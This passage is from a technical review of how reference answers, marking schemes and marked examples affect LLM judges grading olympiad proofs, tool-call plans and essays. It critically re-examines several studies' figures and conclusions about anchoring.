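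The experts' marks are also not fully independent of the schemes, because the experts graded with the schemes in front of them. When the team gave o3 new schemes written from the same official solutions, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with a second scheme from Gemini and to 1.20 with one that o3 had written. Some of the judge's agreement with the experts therefore comes from using the same scheme. If a scheme gave too little credit to an unfinished proof by an unusual method and the expert followed it, a judge that also followed it would look accurate.

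### Credit for looking like the scheme

The best judge in the study, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with the solution, the scheme and the flexible prompt, and takes the median mark. Its mean absolute error was 0.93 points. It marked 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. To find the causes of these errors, the team read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were wrong by two points or more.

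Some of the proofs given too many marks had the same structure as the marking scheme, with matching sections, lemmas and a final condition, but their central claim was false. In a solution to a 2025 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad problem, o3 did several correct manipulations and then rewrote a key condition incorrectly, which made a range of values appear to satisfy the requirement when they did not. A judge that checks for each part the scheme expects will find them all, and can miss that the argument connecting them is false.

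Other over-marked proofs contained a fatal mistake that the judge treated as a missing detail. DeepSeek-R1 based one proof on the claim that a certain function is never negative, which has simple counterexamples. ProofGrader gave partial credit, as if the claim were true and only needed justification. ProofGrader also gave too much credit to elaborate methods. Gemini built one proof around a "height function" but never checked that its paths did not cross, which the proof required.

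The under-marking had different causes. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid proof. The experts marked the final argument, but ProofGrader deducted marks for the abandoned attempt. In other cases the judge penalised one mistake twice or required justification for trivial steps.

The team does not list the use of a different method among the causes of the judge's large errors. The nearest case is a solution that used coordinates for a USAMO geometry problem. The approach was valid, but o3 had mislabelled a point, and ProofGrader treated everything after it as unproven. The team attributes the grading error to the mislabelled point, though the method may have made the judge less forgiving. Because the team inspected only large errors, it would have missed a judge that regularly took one point off unfamiliar proofs.

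### Matching each proof to its nearest reference

Another remedy is to collect several reference solutions and grade each candidate against the most similar one. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) did this in *RefGrader* with solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum, where olympiad enthusiasts discuss contest problems. They argue that a model that can solve a problem one way may still be unable to assess how much progress an unfinished proof has made using another approach, so it needs a reference solution that uses the same approach as the proof.

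Gemini 2.5 Pro carries out all five steps of the full procedure:

1. **Cluster the references.** The model keeps the forum posts that attempt a solution and lists the two to five main ideas in each. Posts with the same ideas in the same order form a cluster, and the model picks one post to represent it.
2. **Match the candidate.** The model lists the candidate's main ideas and chooses the cluster that agrees with them for longest from the beginning.
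3. **Analyse the matched solution.** The model explains what each main idea achieves and breaks it into smaller steps.
4. **Build a marking scheme.** The model divides 7 points among the main ideas and sets half-point deductions for missing smaller steps.
5. **Grade.** The model looks for errors, traces which later steps depend on them and awards points from the scheme.

The clusters, analyses and schemes do not depend on the candidate, so the model can prepare them once and reuse them. For the theorem above, the forum would probably supply one cluster of proofs that factorise and another of proofs that use remainders. The candidate who checked five of the six remainders would then be marked on a scheme that gives points for reducing the problem to six cases and for checking them, and would earn most of the marks.

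The matching rule can work poorly when a candidate uses the same ideas as a reference but in a different order. The prompt matches on the first idea and uses later shared ideas only to break ties. Suppose a candidate uses ideas B, A and C, in that order. One reference uses A, B and C, and another uses B, D and E. The second reference wins because it starts with the same idea as the candidate, although the first reference shares all three ideas.

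Mahdavi and colleagues tested the procedure on two sets of solutions. One has 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems from the IMO shortlist, the pool from which the contest's problems are chosen. The other has solutions by a dozen models to 2025 IMO and USAMO problems, with human marks from the website MathArena. The table gives the mean absolute error out of 7.

| Method | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
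|---|---|---|
| Blind, in one call | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Nearest reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Nearest reference and a scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Scheme with more points for harder ideas | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Scheme combining difficulty and milestones | 1.50 | 1.36 |

The nearest reference alone barely reduced the error on MathArena. It improved the order of the solutions, raising the rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.72, but the marks remained far too high. Most of the improvement came with the scheme, as it did for Ma and colleagues. Extra computing does not explain the improvement, because averaging repeated runs of the blind judge did not produce a similar gain.

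The milestone scheme is a second way to accommodate alternative routes. Its prompt instructs the model to describe what a candidate must prove and leave the method open. For example, it offers points for establishing a lower bound rather than for applying a named inequality to certain pairs of terms. The scheme that weights ideas by difficulty follows the steps of the matched solution. The two schemes performed about equally, although the milestone scheme should have done clearly better if alternative routes were still causing many errors after matching. Perhaps matching had already given most candidates a suitable reference, or few candidates took unusual routes.

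In the experiment, a well-matched reference and scheme reduced marking errors, but an arbitrary official solution might have done nearly as well. We can't tell, because the team did not compare one reference with several, and every version with a reference used the clusters and the matching.

The shortlist results are also limited because Gemini was marking only its own solutions. In the study by Ma and colleagues, Gemini gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many on average, even when it had a solution and marking scheme, but its marks for o3's proofs were about right.

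### When contradicting the reference counts as an error

In the last step, the RefGrader prompt describes the reference solution as "guaranteed correct" and tells the judge to flag any statement that contradicts it. This is logically sound because true statements in two correct proofs can't contradict each other, even if the proofs look completely different. The rule also gives the judge an easy way to find errors it might miss when checking the algebra.

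The difficulty is recognising a contradiction. The prompt's examples of contradictions include "different numerical values for the same quantity". One USAMO 2025 problem asks for a proof that some number $N$ exists such that, for every odd $n$ above $N$, the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are all greater than $d$. A standard solution uses $N = 2^{k-1}(d+1)$, but any larger number also works, since it only excludes more values of $n$. A candidate can therefore give a correct proof with a different $N$, which looks like a different value for the same quantity. Two proofs may also use the same letter for different things.

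The rule also depends on the reference being correct, and the procedure does little to ensure that it is. The clustering prompt includes an instruction to keep attempts even if they are "potentially incorrect". Priority then goes to the shortest coherent post, followed by originality and good typesetting, and no later step checks the chosen post for errors. The team describes the references as correct, so it may have screened the posts beforehand.

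Matching could make such a mistake worse. If a forum post has the same flawed main idea as the candidate, the two are likely to be matched. The judge would then have a reference that contains the same error and an instruction to trust it. In the physics follow-up study, judges that had found an error when grading blind often passed it when the reference answer shared it.

Another rule penalises unfinished alternatives much more than unfinished versions of the reference. A candidate who replaces one of the reference's main ideas with a different one must justify it completely or earn nothing for that part, "even if the core insight is correct". Under the factorisation scheme, the candidate who forgot the sixth remainder would score 0, while the one who never showed divisibility by 3 would still score 4. The rule does no harm when the matching step finds a reference that follows the candidate's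 route, but it matters for the most original proofs, which have no such reference.

### Flawed copies of the official solution

The studies discussed so far graded proofs that models wrote from scratch. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted errors into the reference solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. Each error was meant to lose a particular number of points under the marking scheme. The resulting 48 candidates follow the reference closely, so they directly test whether a judge gives credit for resemblance, though none takes an alternative route.

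The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and the scheme, and the best blind result was 0.53.

The team also reported how much four of the judges over- or under-marked on average when given the reference and scheme. One column below shows results with ProofGrader's prompt, taking the most common mark from 16 runs. The other shows results with MABGrader, the team's own method.

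| Judge | ProofGrader's prompt | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.21 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.71 | −0.60 |

Three of the four judges erred mainly by being too lenient, giving 1.3 to 2.2 points too many out of 7. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was somewhat too strict.

With MABGrader, the model writes a defence of every mark from 0 to 7 and then rates how fair each one is. It has 16 rounds and uses more of them on the marks that have rated well so far. This removed most of the leniency in Kimi and Gemini but made Qwen too strict. It may help because the judge considers the case for a low mark before settling on a high one. The method requires a marking scheme that fits the reference solution closely, and the experiment does not show how it would handle a proof that differs from both.

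The high marks alone don't prove that resemblance was the cause, since judges are often lenient with flawed proofs of any kind. A smaller result is more suggestive, in which the team ran two Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched off on flawed solutions of the same type. The 9B model over-marked by 0.6 points when grading blind and by 3.2 with the reference and scheme. Under the same change, the 27B model went from marking 3.4 points too low to 1.5 too high.

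In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the same materials made every judge less generous, including GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers. The candidates were independent attempts, and many probably looked quite different from the official solution. A weak judge comparing a lightly altered copy with the original, however, will find that nearly everything matches. This explanation of the difference is plausible but untested, because the two studies also used different judges and prompts. A fair test would include flawed proofs that earn the same human marks but do not resemble the reference.

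### How to isolate the effect of an alternative route

None of these olympiad studies separately measures how often judges reject valid proofs that take a different route from the reference. The Melbourne engineering study did count marking errors caused by valid approaches that its scheme had not anticipated, but found only about seven. The flexible prompt rules and multiple references are both meant to prevent this error in proofs, but their effect on it has not been measured.

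Some evidence suggests that strong judges handle complete alternative proofs fairly well. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, human judges labelled 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 matched the human verdict 90.8% of the time, and human judges agreed with each other on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that even their blind judge separated complete solutions from incomplete ones well. A complete proof contains everything the judge needs to check it. Unfinished proofs by unusual methods are the greater worry, because the judge has to estimate the value of work that no marking scheme describes.

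The basic test for anchoring changes only the reference, and it would settle the question if both references were correct and took different routes. In the example, the judge would grade the same remainder proof twice, first with the factorisation as the reference and then with another remainder proof. Repeating this with complete and unfinished candidates would show where the loss occurs, and running it with and without the mapping rules would show how much of the loss those rules prevent. RefGrader's forum clusters could supply the references for any problem with at least two clusters, once someone had checked that the posts were correct.

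## Tool-using agents graded against a reference sequence of calls

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a search engine or a company database. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments (the inputs). Tool use is also known as function calling, as in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark for it. A reference sequence lists, in order, the calls that would complete a task. As with proofs, a different sequence may be just as good, but harmless changes are easier to define for tool calls, because two calls can be made in either order if neither uses the other's output.

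*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how a reference sequence affects LLM judges. The team, from the business software company ServiceNow, generated 3,808 artificial records from 15 business areas. Each record has a user's request, 8 to 19 available tools and a reference sequence of two to five calls. The request comes in easy, medium and hard wordings, which get vaguer as they get harder, but the reference stays the same.

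In one hard request, a customer who spent $184.73 at about 9:45 one morning wants to know how abnormal the purchase looks. The customer usually makes five transactions a day, totaling about $312.50. The reference has three calls: score how unusual the timing is, score how unusual the amount is, and combine the two scores.

### Four scores and a harmless swap

Five models, from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, wrote plans for these requests without running any tools. A rule-based scorer that uses no language model then compared each plan with the reference and gave it four scores between 0 and 1.

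- **Tool selection** starts at 1 and falls for every missing or extra tool.
- **Parameter structure** checks the names of the arguments but ignores their values. A call gets half credit if it has every argument in the reference plus some extra ones.
- **Sequence accuracy** is the share of positions in the reference where the plan has the same tool.
- **Query coverage** is the share of the reference's tools that appear anywhere in the plan. Extra tools cost nothing.

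If the reference has $n$ calls and the plan has the same tool as the reference at $k$ of those $n$ positions, sequence accuracy is

$$p^{\text{seq}} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

For the customer's request, Llama-3.3-70B scored the amount first, then the timing, and then combined them. Only the third position matches, so

$$p^{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.33.$$

The swap is harmless because neither of the first two calls uses the other's output. The plan got full marks on the other three scores. As a judge, QwQ-32B gave it full marks on all four, with and without the reference. That follows the judge's instructions, which were to assess whether the order is logical and did not mention matching positions.

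Developers have other ways to score order. MLflow's *Google ADK* page describes an evaluation tool with three settings: an exact match, the expected calls in order with extras allowed, and the expected calls in any order. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, suggests ignoring order when, for example, an agent must look up the weather and events in a city. *Cutscene Agent* (2026), a system that makes animated 3D scenes, counts broken dependencies, which are calls made before a call they rely on. The table applies three of these rules to the customer's request.

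| Plan | Position by position | Any order | Share of dependencies respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, amount, combine (the reference) | 1 | Pass | 1 |
| Amount, timing, combine | 0.33 | Pass | 1 |
| Combine, amount, timing | 0.33 | Pass | 0 |

The last plan combines two scores before it has either of them. Matching by position gives it the same mark as the harmless swap, and the any-order rule passes both, so only the dependency rule distinguishes them. *M^3-Bench* (2025) also allows for alternative routes by ignoring the order of independent calls within a step. *AuditKIT* (2026) lets a reference list several valid routes and scores the plan against one of them, usually the closest match.

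### What changed when judges saw the reference

Six LLM judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on the same four criteria, once with the reference sequence in the prompt and once without. This produced 321,648 pairs of evaluations. The team measured agreement with the rule-based scorer as

$$100 \times \left(1 - \text{average } |p - \ell|\right),$$

where $p$ is the scorer's mark and $\ell$ is the judge's. The table gives averages over the plans from the four open models, which are the ones the team used for its main comparison.

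| Judge | Overall agreement: blind | With reference | Change | Sequence only: blind | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.1 | 82.2 | −3.9 | 80.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 84.9 | −1.5 | 80.7 | 72.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.8 | 84.6 | −0.2 | 79.5 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 | 85.8 | +0.2 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6 | 88.6 | +3.0 | 79.4 | 82.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6 | 89.1 | +3.5 | 79.9 | 84.8 |

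The reference lowered agreement for Gemini and GPT-5.4 and raised it for QwQ and GPT-OSS-120B. Including the plans that GPT-5.4 wrote made all four changes smaller but reversed none of them. Gemini's agreement fell only on the sequence score, by 16 points. Switching off QwQ's reasoning before answering changed its agreement by at most 0.3 points, so its gain did not depend on that reasoning.

A judge that agrees less with the scorer may not be judging worse. The scorer's marks depend on the reference, even though the verdict a candidate deserves does not. A judge that copies the reference's order will therefore agree with the scorer even when both wrongly penalize a candidate for harmlessly swapping two calls. Some of QwQ's improvement could be due to this anchoring.

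High agreement without the reference is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, because both prompts tell the judge to give full marks unless there is a clear structural fault. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an agreement equal to the plans' average rule-based score. The table compares this baseline with the judge's actual agreement on Llama-3.3-70B's plans.

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
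|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks for every plan | 96.1 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Gemini, blind | 95.7 | 92.2 | 84.6 |
| Gemini, with reference | 90.5 | 86.5 | 82.2 |
| QwQ, blind | 95.6 | 92.1 | 84.4 |
| QwQ, with reference | 96.6 | 93.6 | 87.5 |

(The top row may weight the records slightly differently, so small gaps mean little.)

Without the reference, neither QwQ nor Gemini did noticeably better than giving every plan full marks. With it, QwQ did better than that and Gemini did worse. Verma and colleagues found that without a reference, all six judges had similar agreement on hard requests, mostly 77% to 82%, and attributed this mainly to the difficulty of the task. But the judges would also have similar agreement if they gave nearly every plan full marks.

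### Did the judges penalise harmless reordering?

Verma and colleagues attribute the losses to over-anchoring. They say Gemini and GPT-5.4 mark down plans that do the same job as the reference in a different order. But the rule-based scorer marks these plans down too, so a judge that started doing so would usually agree with the scorer more.

In the three-call example, the scorer gives the swapped plan 0.33. A judge that gives the plan full marks has a sequence agreement of 33%, compared with 83% for half marks and 67% for a zero. Sequences in this benchmark have two to five calls. When any two calls are swapped in a sequence of these lengths, half marks are always closer to the scorer's mark than full marks are, and a zero is further from it than full marks only in five-call sequences.

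The loss must come mostly from another source, and the results on easy requests point to under-marking. Averaged over the four open models, Gemini's agreement fell by 6.1 points on easy requests and by less than one point on hard ones. The models got most easy requests right, so a judge had little room to give them too much credit. Llama-3.3-70B's plans for easy requests earned 96.1% of the marks from the scorer, so a judge can over-mark them by at most 3.9 points on average. With the reference, Gemini's marks differed from the scorer's by 9.5 points, so at least 5.6 of those points must come from marks below the scorer's. Without the reference, the total difference in both directions was only 4.3 points. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives at least 4.7 points of under-marking out of 8.6.

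With the reference in the prompt, Gemini seems to have withheld sequence marks from plans that the scorer rated as well ordered. Most of those plans make their calls in the reference's order, so this result is the opposite of what the team's explanation predicts.

The team does not publish an example of this, so we can only guess the reason. The reference sequences record which calls can run in parallel, and a judge might mark a plan down for listing such calls one after another. The scorer would ignore that difference because it compares only names and positions. When it scores the sequence, it also ignores extra calls at the end of a plan, which a judge comparing the plan with the reference might penalize.

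ServiceNow has released the plans and verdicts, so researchers could rescore them with a rule that counts broken dependencies. If Gemini's agreement still fell when it was given the reference, the position rule could not be the cause of the drop.

### Three published cases of excess credit

To illustrate over-anchoring, Verma and colleagues picked three of the 1,322 cases in which Gemini graded a plan for a hard request. They considered only plans that had lost marks from the rule-based scorer on at least one of the four scores. Gemini also had to have marked the plan higher than the scorer did when it had the reference, and at most slightly higher when it didn't. These criteria select only cases of too much credit, so they could not have turned up one in which the judge penalised harmless reordering. The team does not report how often the reference led Gemini to withhold credit.

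One request is about a cheese with 250 bacteria per gram, left at 20°C for six and a half hours. The user wants the bacteria's growth rate, a safe temperature for storing the cheese for 120 hours, and its shelf life at that temperature. The plan leaves out the shelf-life call, so two of the three positions match and the sequence score is 0.67. With the reference, Gemini gave the sequence full marks and called it logical because the growth rate comes before the temperature. Without the reference, it gave half marks, citing "a redundant, identical tool call".

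According to the team, Gemini compared the candidate's calls with the start of the reference and did not check whether any were missing. This would be credit by association, in which a judge credits the candidate with something that only the reference contains. The flawed copies of official olympiad solutions pose a similar danger.

But the case is weak evidence. The prompt covers the order of the calls under one heading and missing parts of the request under another, so full marks for the order are defensible. Without the reference, Gemini did not flag the missing call either, and its verdict ended up closer to the scorer's because it faulted something else.

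The second case is a question about cloud computing costs. The bill has reached $4,800 after 15 days, the normal rate is $250 a day, and the user asks whether costs will exceed an $8,000 budget over the remaining ten days. One call in the plan needs a predicted trend that no earlier call produces. Gemini flagged this without the reference, but with it gave the sequence full marks and described the two calls as independent. This looks like a real fault that Gemini missed because of the reference.

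However, the published marks are hard to reconcile with the formula. The team describes the reference as having two calls, which allows a sequence score of 0, 0.5 or 1, but gives the scorer's mark as 0.33. The scorer also checks only the names of the tools and arguments, so the plan must have lost marks for something other than the missing input that Gemini found.

In the third case, a power-grid operator is drawing 8,450 kW of a possible 12,000 kW, expects to need another 1,200 kW, and asks whether everything is okay. The plan has three analysis calls, while the reference has two. Gemini gave the plan full marks for query coverage with the reference and half marks without the reference, citing the lack of a call to combine the results into an answer. The team reports that the scorer gave a coverage score of 0.67 and attributes this to the extra call. But coverage ignores extra calls, and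 a reference with two tools cannot produce a score of 0.67. If the plan included both of the reference's tools, its coverage was 1 and Gemini's full marks were correct.

The team says Gemini's explanations in these cases referred explicitly to the reference, but none of the three printed explanations mentions it. The cases show that Gemini's verdict on the same plan can change when the prompt includes a reference. They are poor evidence for why its agreement fell, since the fall on easy requests came largely from Gemini withholding credit.

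### A reference from a different record

In a control experiment, the team replaced the reference with one from a randomly chosen record whose calls had the same pattern of dependencies. QwQ and Gemini then graded Llama-3.3-70B's plans again. The table gives the resulting agreement, with the main experiment's figures for the true reference in the last column.

| Judge and wording | No reference | Mismatched reference | True reference | True reference, main experiment |
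|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, easy | 95.6 | 95.5 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| QwQ, medium | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| QwQ, hard | 84.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| Gemini, easy | 95.7 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| Gemini, medium | 92.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Gemini, hard | 84.6 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 82.2 |

In the control experiment, Gemini's agreement on medium and hard requests was the same with the mismatched reference as with the true one. Verma and colleagues interpret this as "pure anchoring", meaning that Gemini anchors to any reference regardless of its content. Because QwQ's agreement stayed close to the blind level, they conclude that it reasons independently when the reference makes no sense.

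Gemini evidently did not follow the mismatched references. They come from other tasks and usually contain different tools, so a judge that followed them would have rejected almost everything. If Gemini had given only zeros, its agreement on easy requests would have been about 4%, but it was 92.5%. The result is more consistent with an effect of having *any* reference in the prompt. In the finance and maths experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, by contrast, judges did about as well with a random reference as with none.

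The wording around the reference could also be responsible. The two prompts differ in more than the reference, although the team describes them as otherwise identical. The prompt with the reference instructs the judge to "assume the programmatic judge is the ground truth" and asks whether prerequisites come earlier. The blind prompt asks instead whether analysis comes before decisions, and tells the judge to accept any tool that plausibly helps.

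Changes in prompt wording had effects of a similar size elsewhere in the study. When the team changed the default mark in the blind prompt from 1 to 0.5, average agreement on hard requests rose by 0.4 to 5.6 points, depending on which model wrote the plans. For one judge, replacing the detailed scoring rules with a general instruction lowered agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. A marking scheme also made a large difference in grading proofs. The team could have isolated the effect of the reference by using the same prompt with the reference left blank.

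QwQ's results in the control experiment are not very informative, because its scores with the true reference and with no reference were within a point of each other. A mismatched reference would give nearly the same score whether it had no effect or helped as much as the true reference.

The main experiment's figures for the true reference are substantially higher than the control experiment's in three of the six rows, by 1.3 points for QwQ on medium requests and by about 3 points for both judges on hard ones. Both experiments used the same number of plans, and the control figures lie outside the main experiment's 95% confidence intervals. The team does not explain the difference. In both hard rows, the control experiment has the same figure for the true and mismatched references, which could mean that someone copied a number into the wrong column, but that would not explain the medium row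 for QwQ.

The main experiment's figures strengthen the conclusion about QwQ and weaken the one about Gemini. On hard requests, the true reference raised QwQ's agreement by 3.1 points and the mismatched one by only 0.2, as one would expect from a judge that uses relevant references and ignores irrelevant ones. For Gemini, the mismatched reference lowered agreement on hard requests by 3.3 points more than the true one did, so the content of the reference would affect its verdicts after all.

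### The human check of 120 records

The scorer's marks are useful only if its rules are sound, and such rules often fail in other tests of agents. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 200 results from version 4 of BFCL, whose record format AgentJudgeBench borrows. The experts disagreed with BFCL's rule-based scorer on 40 of them. In another benchmark, a user cancelled two reservations and asked what the other flights cost. The agent correctly answered $402 + $306 = $708, but the scorer failed it because the expected answer of $1,628 included the cancelled reservations. The experts also disagreed with LLM judges on 12 of 89 results in one benchmark and 29 of 95 in another, so the judges were not clearly better than the rules.

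Verma and colleagues checked their scorer on 120 plans for hard requests. Most of these plans had lost marks. One person reviewed each plan and agreed or disagreed with its four scores.

| Score | Human agreed with the scorer |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 111 of 120 |
| Parameter structure | 99 of 120 |
| Sequence accuracy | 117 of 120 |
| Query coverage | 118 of 120 |

Overall agreement was 92.7%. Most disagreements over parameter structure involved extra arguments that the tool allows but the reference does not use. Some disagreements over tool selection involved different tools that do the same job, such as one that *validates* legal limits and one that *assesses* them.

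The reviewers could see both the reference and the scorer's marks, which may have anchored them, so the check may overstate how often they would have reached the same marks independently. Near-total agreement on sequence accuracy does not show that people would give a harmless swap only 0.33, especially since the team does not report how many of the 120 plans contained one.

The team also replaced the 35 disputed marks with the reviewers' own and measured each judge's agreement again. QwQ dropped from first place to third, and GPT-OSS-120B became the judge closest to human opinion. These figures cannot be right as described. Agreement is an average over 480 marks, so changing 35 of them can move it by at most 35/480, or 7.3 points. The published drops exceed that for four of the six judges, including 8.6 points for QwQ and 10.2 for Gemini. All of these verdicts came from prompts that included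 the reference, so the check cannot show whether the reference moved Gemini's marks closer to human judgement or further from it.

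## Example answers that carry a mark

A reference answer shows the judge what is correct. Some marking prompts also state the mark the reference earned, or include several example answers with a mark beside each. These marks show the judge how strict to be. Without them, a judge may see exactly what is wrong with an essay but be unable to tell whether it would get 52 or 66 on the course.

If the reference $r$ carries a mark $s$, the verdict also depends on $s$ and becomes $J(q, r, s, c)$. A judge can use $s$ properly by comparing the candidate with the example and marking it above or below $s$. It can also give marks near $s$ whatever the candidate is like, which is close to anchoring in the original psychological sense.

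### Reference answers scored from 1 to 5

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group defined scoring bias as a shift in a judge's scores when part of the scoring prompt changes. In reference answer score bias, that part is the score attached to the reference answer. The definition also covers shifts towards the right score, so it is broader than anchoring.

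The team used FLASK, a benchmark with 2,001 human-scored answers. Each question comes with a reference answer worth 5, the top score. To get references worth 1 to 4, the team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o take turns as writer and reviewer. The writer tried to match the scoring guide's description of the target score, and tried again until the reviewer agreed that the answer fitted it. The judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small. Each scored the answers with no reference and with references at each of the five levels.

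When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek and both Qwen models tended to give candidates a similar score, but a reference scored 5 did not have this effect. With no reference, DeepSeek gave more than half the candidates a 5, and adding a reference scored 5 lowered its scores.

The judges' rank correlation with human scores generally rose with the score of the reference. Most references helped GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Mistral, but only those scored 4 or 5 helped the Qwen models. Qwen3-8B's correlation with GPT-4.1's scores changed the most, by up to nearly 0.2. GPT-4.1 produced those scores with a reference marked 5 in its own prompt, so that figure probably overstates the benefit of top-scoring references. The correlations with human scores do not have this problem.

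Li and colleagues advise using a reference that earns full marks. Their results support this when the reference deserves full marks, but they did not test a mediocre reference marked 5.

### Five marked examples for essay judges

Yeadon and colleagues included an essay experiment in the study that gave judges false physics solutions. They used 60 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Humans wrote some of the essays and language models wrote the others. Five human markers scored the scripts out of 100, and their average mark served as the standard.

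The five judges from the false-solution experiment marked the essays blind, then with a guidance scheme listing course content and ideas an essay might include. In the third condition, they had the scheme and five example scripts with their average human marks. The examples came from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks. Removing these five from the test left 55 scripts.

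In the table, the first two columns of figures are for the committee of all five judges, and the last two describe the individual marks. The standard deviation measures the spread of those marks.

| Condition | Mean error | Rank correlation with humans | Average mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 13.42 | 0.088 | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| Scheme | 12.86 | −0.044 | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| Scheme and examples | 3.16 | 0.034 | 64.0 | 4.3 |
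| Human markers | – | – | 66.3 | 6.1 |

The examples cut the committee's error by three quarters. Every judge improved on its blind marking, and Gemini 3 Pro improved the most, with its error falling from 25.1 marks to 3.4. But the rank correlation stayed near zero, so the committee was no better at telling good scripts from bad ones.

A small example shows how this can happen.

| Essay | Human mark | Judge A | Judge B |
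|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 46 | 69 |
| 2 | 63 | 49 | 60 |
| 3 | 66 | 52 | 66 |
| 4 | 69 | 55 | 72 |
| 5 | 72 | 58 | 63 |

Judge A scores every essay 14 marks too low but ranks them correctly, so its rank correlation is 1. Judge B gives the same five marks as the humans but to the wrong essays. Its average and spread therefore match theirs, and its mean error is only 4.8, yet its rank correlation is 0. Anyone who looked only at the error would choose Judge B, though Judge A's fault is much easier to correct, by adding 14 to every mark.

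In the Durham experiment, a judge could do well without reading the essays. The examples in the published prompt have average human marks of 12.2, 13.0, 13.4, 13.6 and 14.2 out of 20, which is 61 to 71 out of 100. If 90% of scripts fall in that ten-mark range and the marks follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3. A judge that gave every script the average mark would then have an average error of about 2.4 marks (0.8 × 3), which is less than the committee's 3.16.

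### Human markers who barely agreed

The human markers did not agree on the order of the scripts either. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, and their marks for the same script differed by 6.84 on average. Two marks drawn at random from a bell curve with the human standard deviation of 6.1 would differ by about 6.9 on average, so two markers' marks for the same script were about as far apart as marks for two different scripts would be.

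This limits what the experiment can show about the judges. The markers' intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between scripts, was 0.035. Averaging five markers raises it to

$$\frac{5 \times 0.035}{1 + 4 \times 0.035} \approx 0.15.$$

Even a judge that perfectly recognised whatever quality the markers agreed on would correlate with their average mark at only about $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 0.39. With 55 scripts, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.25. The committee's correlation of 0.034 is therefore weak evidence that the judges cannot assess essays. It also doesn't show that the examples damaged the judges' ranking, since the correlation was already close to zero when the judges marked blind.

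DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings were consistent when the team repeated its marking without examples, correlating at above 0.8 from one run to the next. But their average correlation with the human ranking was 0.15 for blind marking and −0.03 with the scheme.

Marked examples changed strictness more than accuracy in a bioinformatics course as well. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that six models were too generous when given marked examples without a marking scheme, and stricter when given a scheme without examples. With both, their strictness fell in between. The differences in accuracy were mostly not statistically significant.

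The choice of examples can matter too. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), LLM grades agreed less with human grades when the examples covered every grade than when they were only the best and worst essays.

Another remedy for harshness is to compare a judge with human markers and correct for the difference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two essay judges could correlate equally well with human scores and still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. It recommends calibrating each judge against human-marked essays, and reports that 30 to 100 such essays are enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove.

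### Earlier scores left in the prompt

When software has a model revise its work until a judge accepts it, the judge's prompt may still include the previous score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested how this affects judges that have no reference answer. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision, numbered the attempt and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4.

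Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition, with average drops of 0.03 to 0.71 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest drop and passed the texts 22 percentage points less often.

Sometimes the presence of an earlier score affected the verdict more than its value did. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt only described it as a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. It made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 may have treated any score below the pass mark as a fail. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27.

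The researchers also used 441 cases from a system that checks whether marketing messages comply with the rules. People had sorted the cases into three categories, and an older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those 222 when it didn't see the older model's label and 25 when the prompt included the wrong label, a drop of 48%. Describing the case as a revision without giving the label did not reduce corrections.

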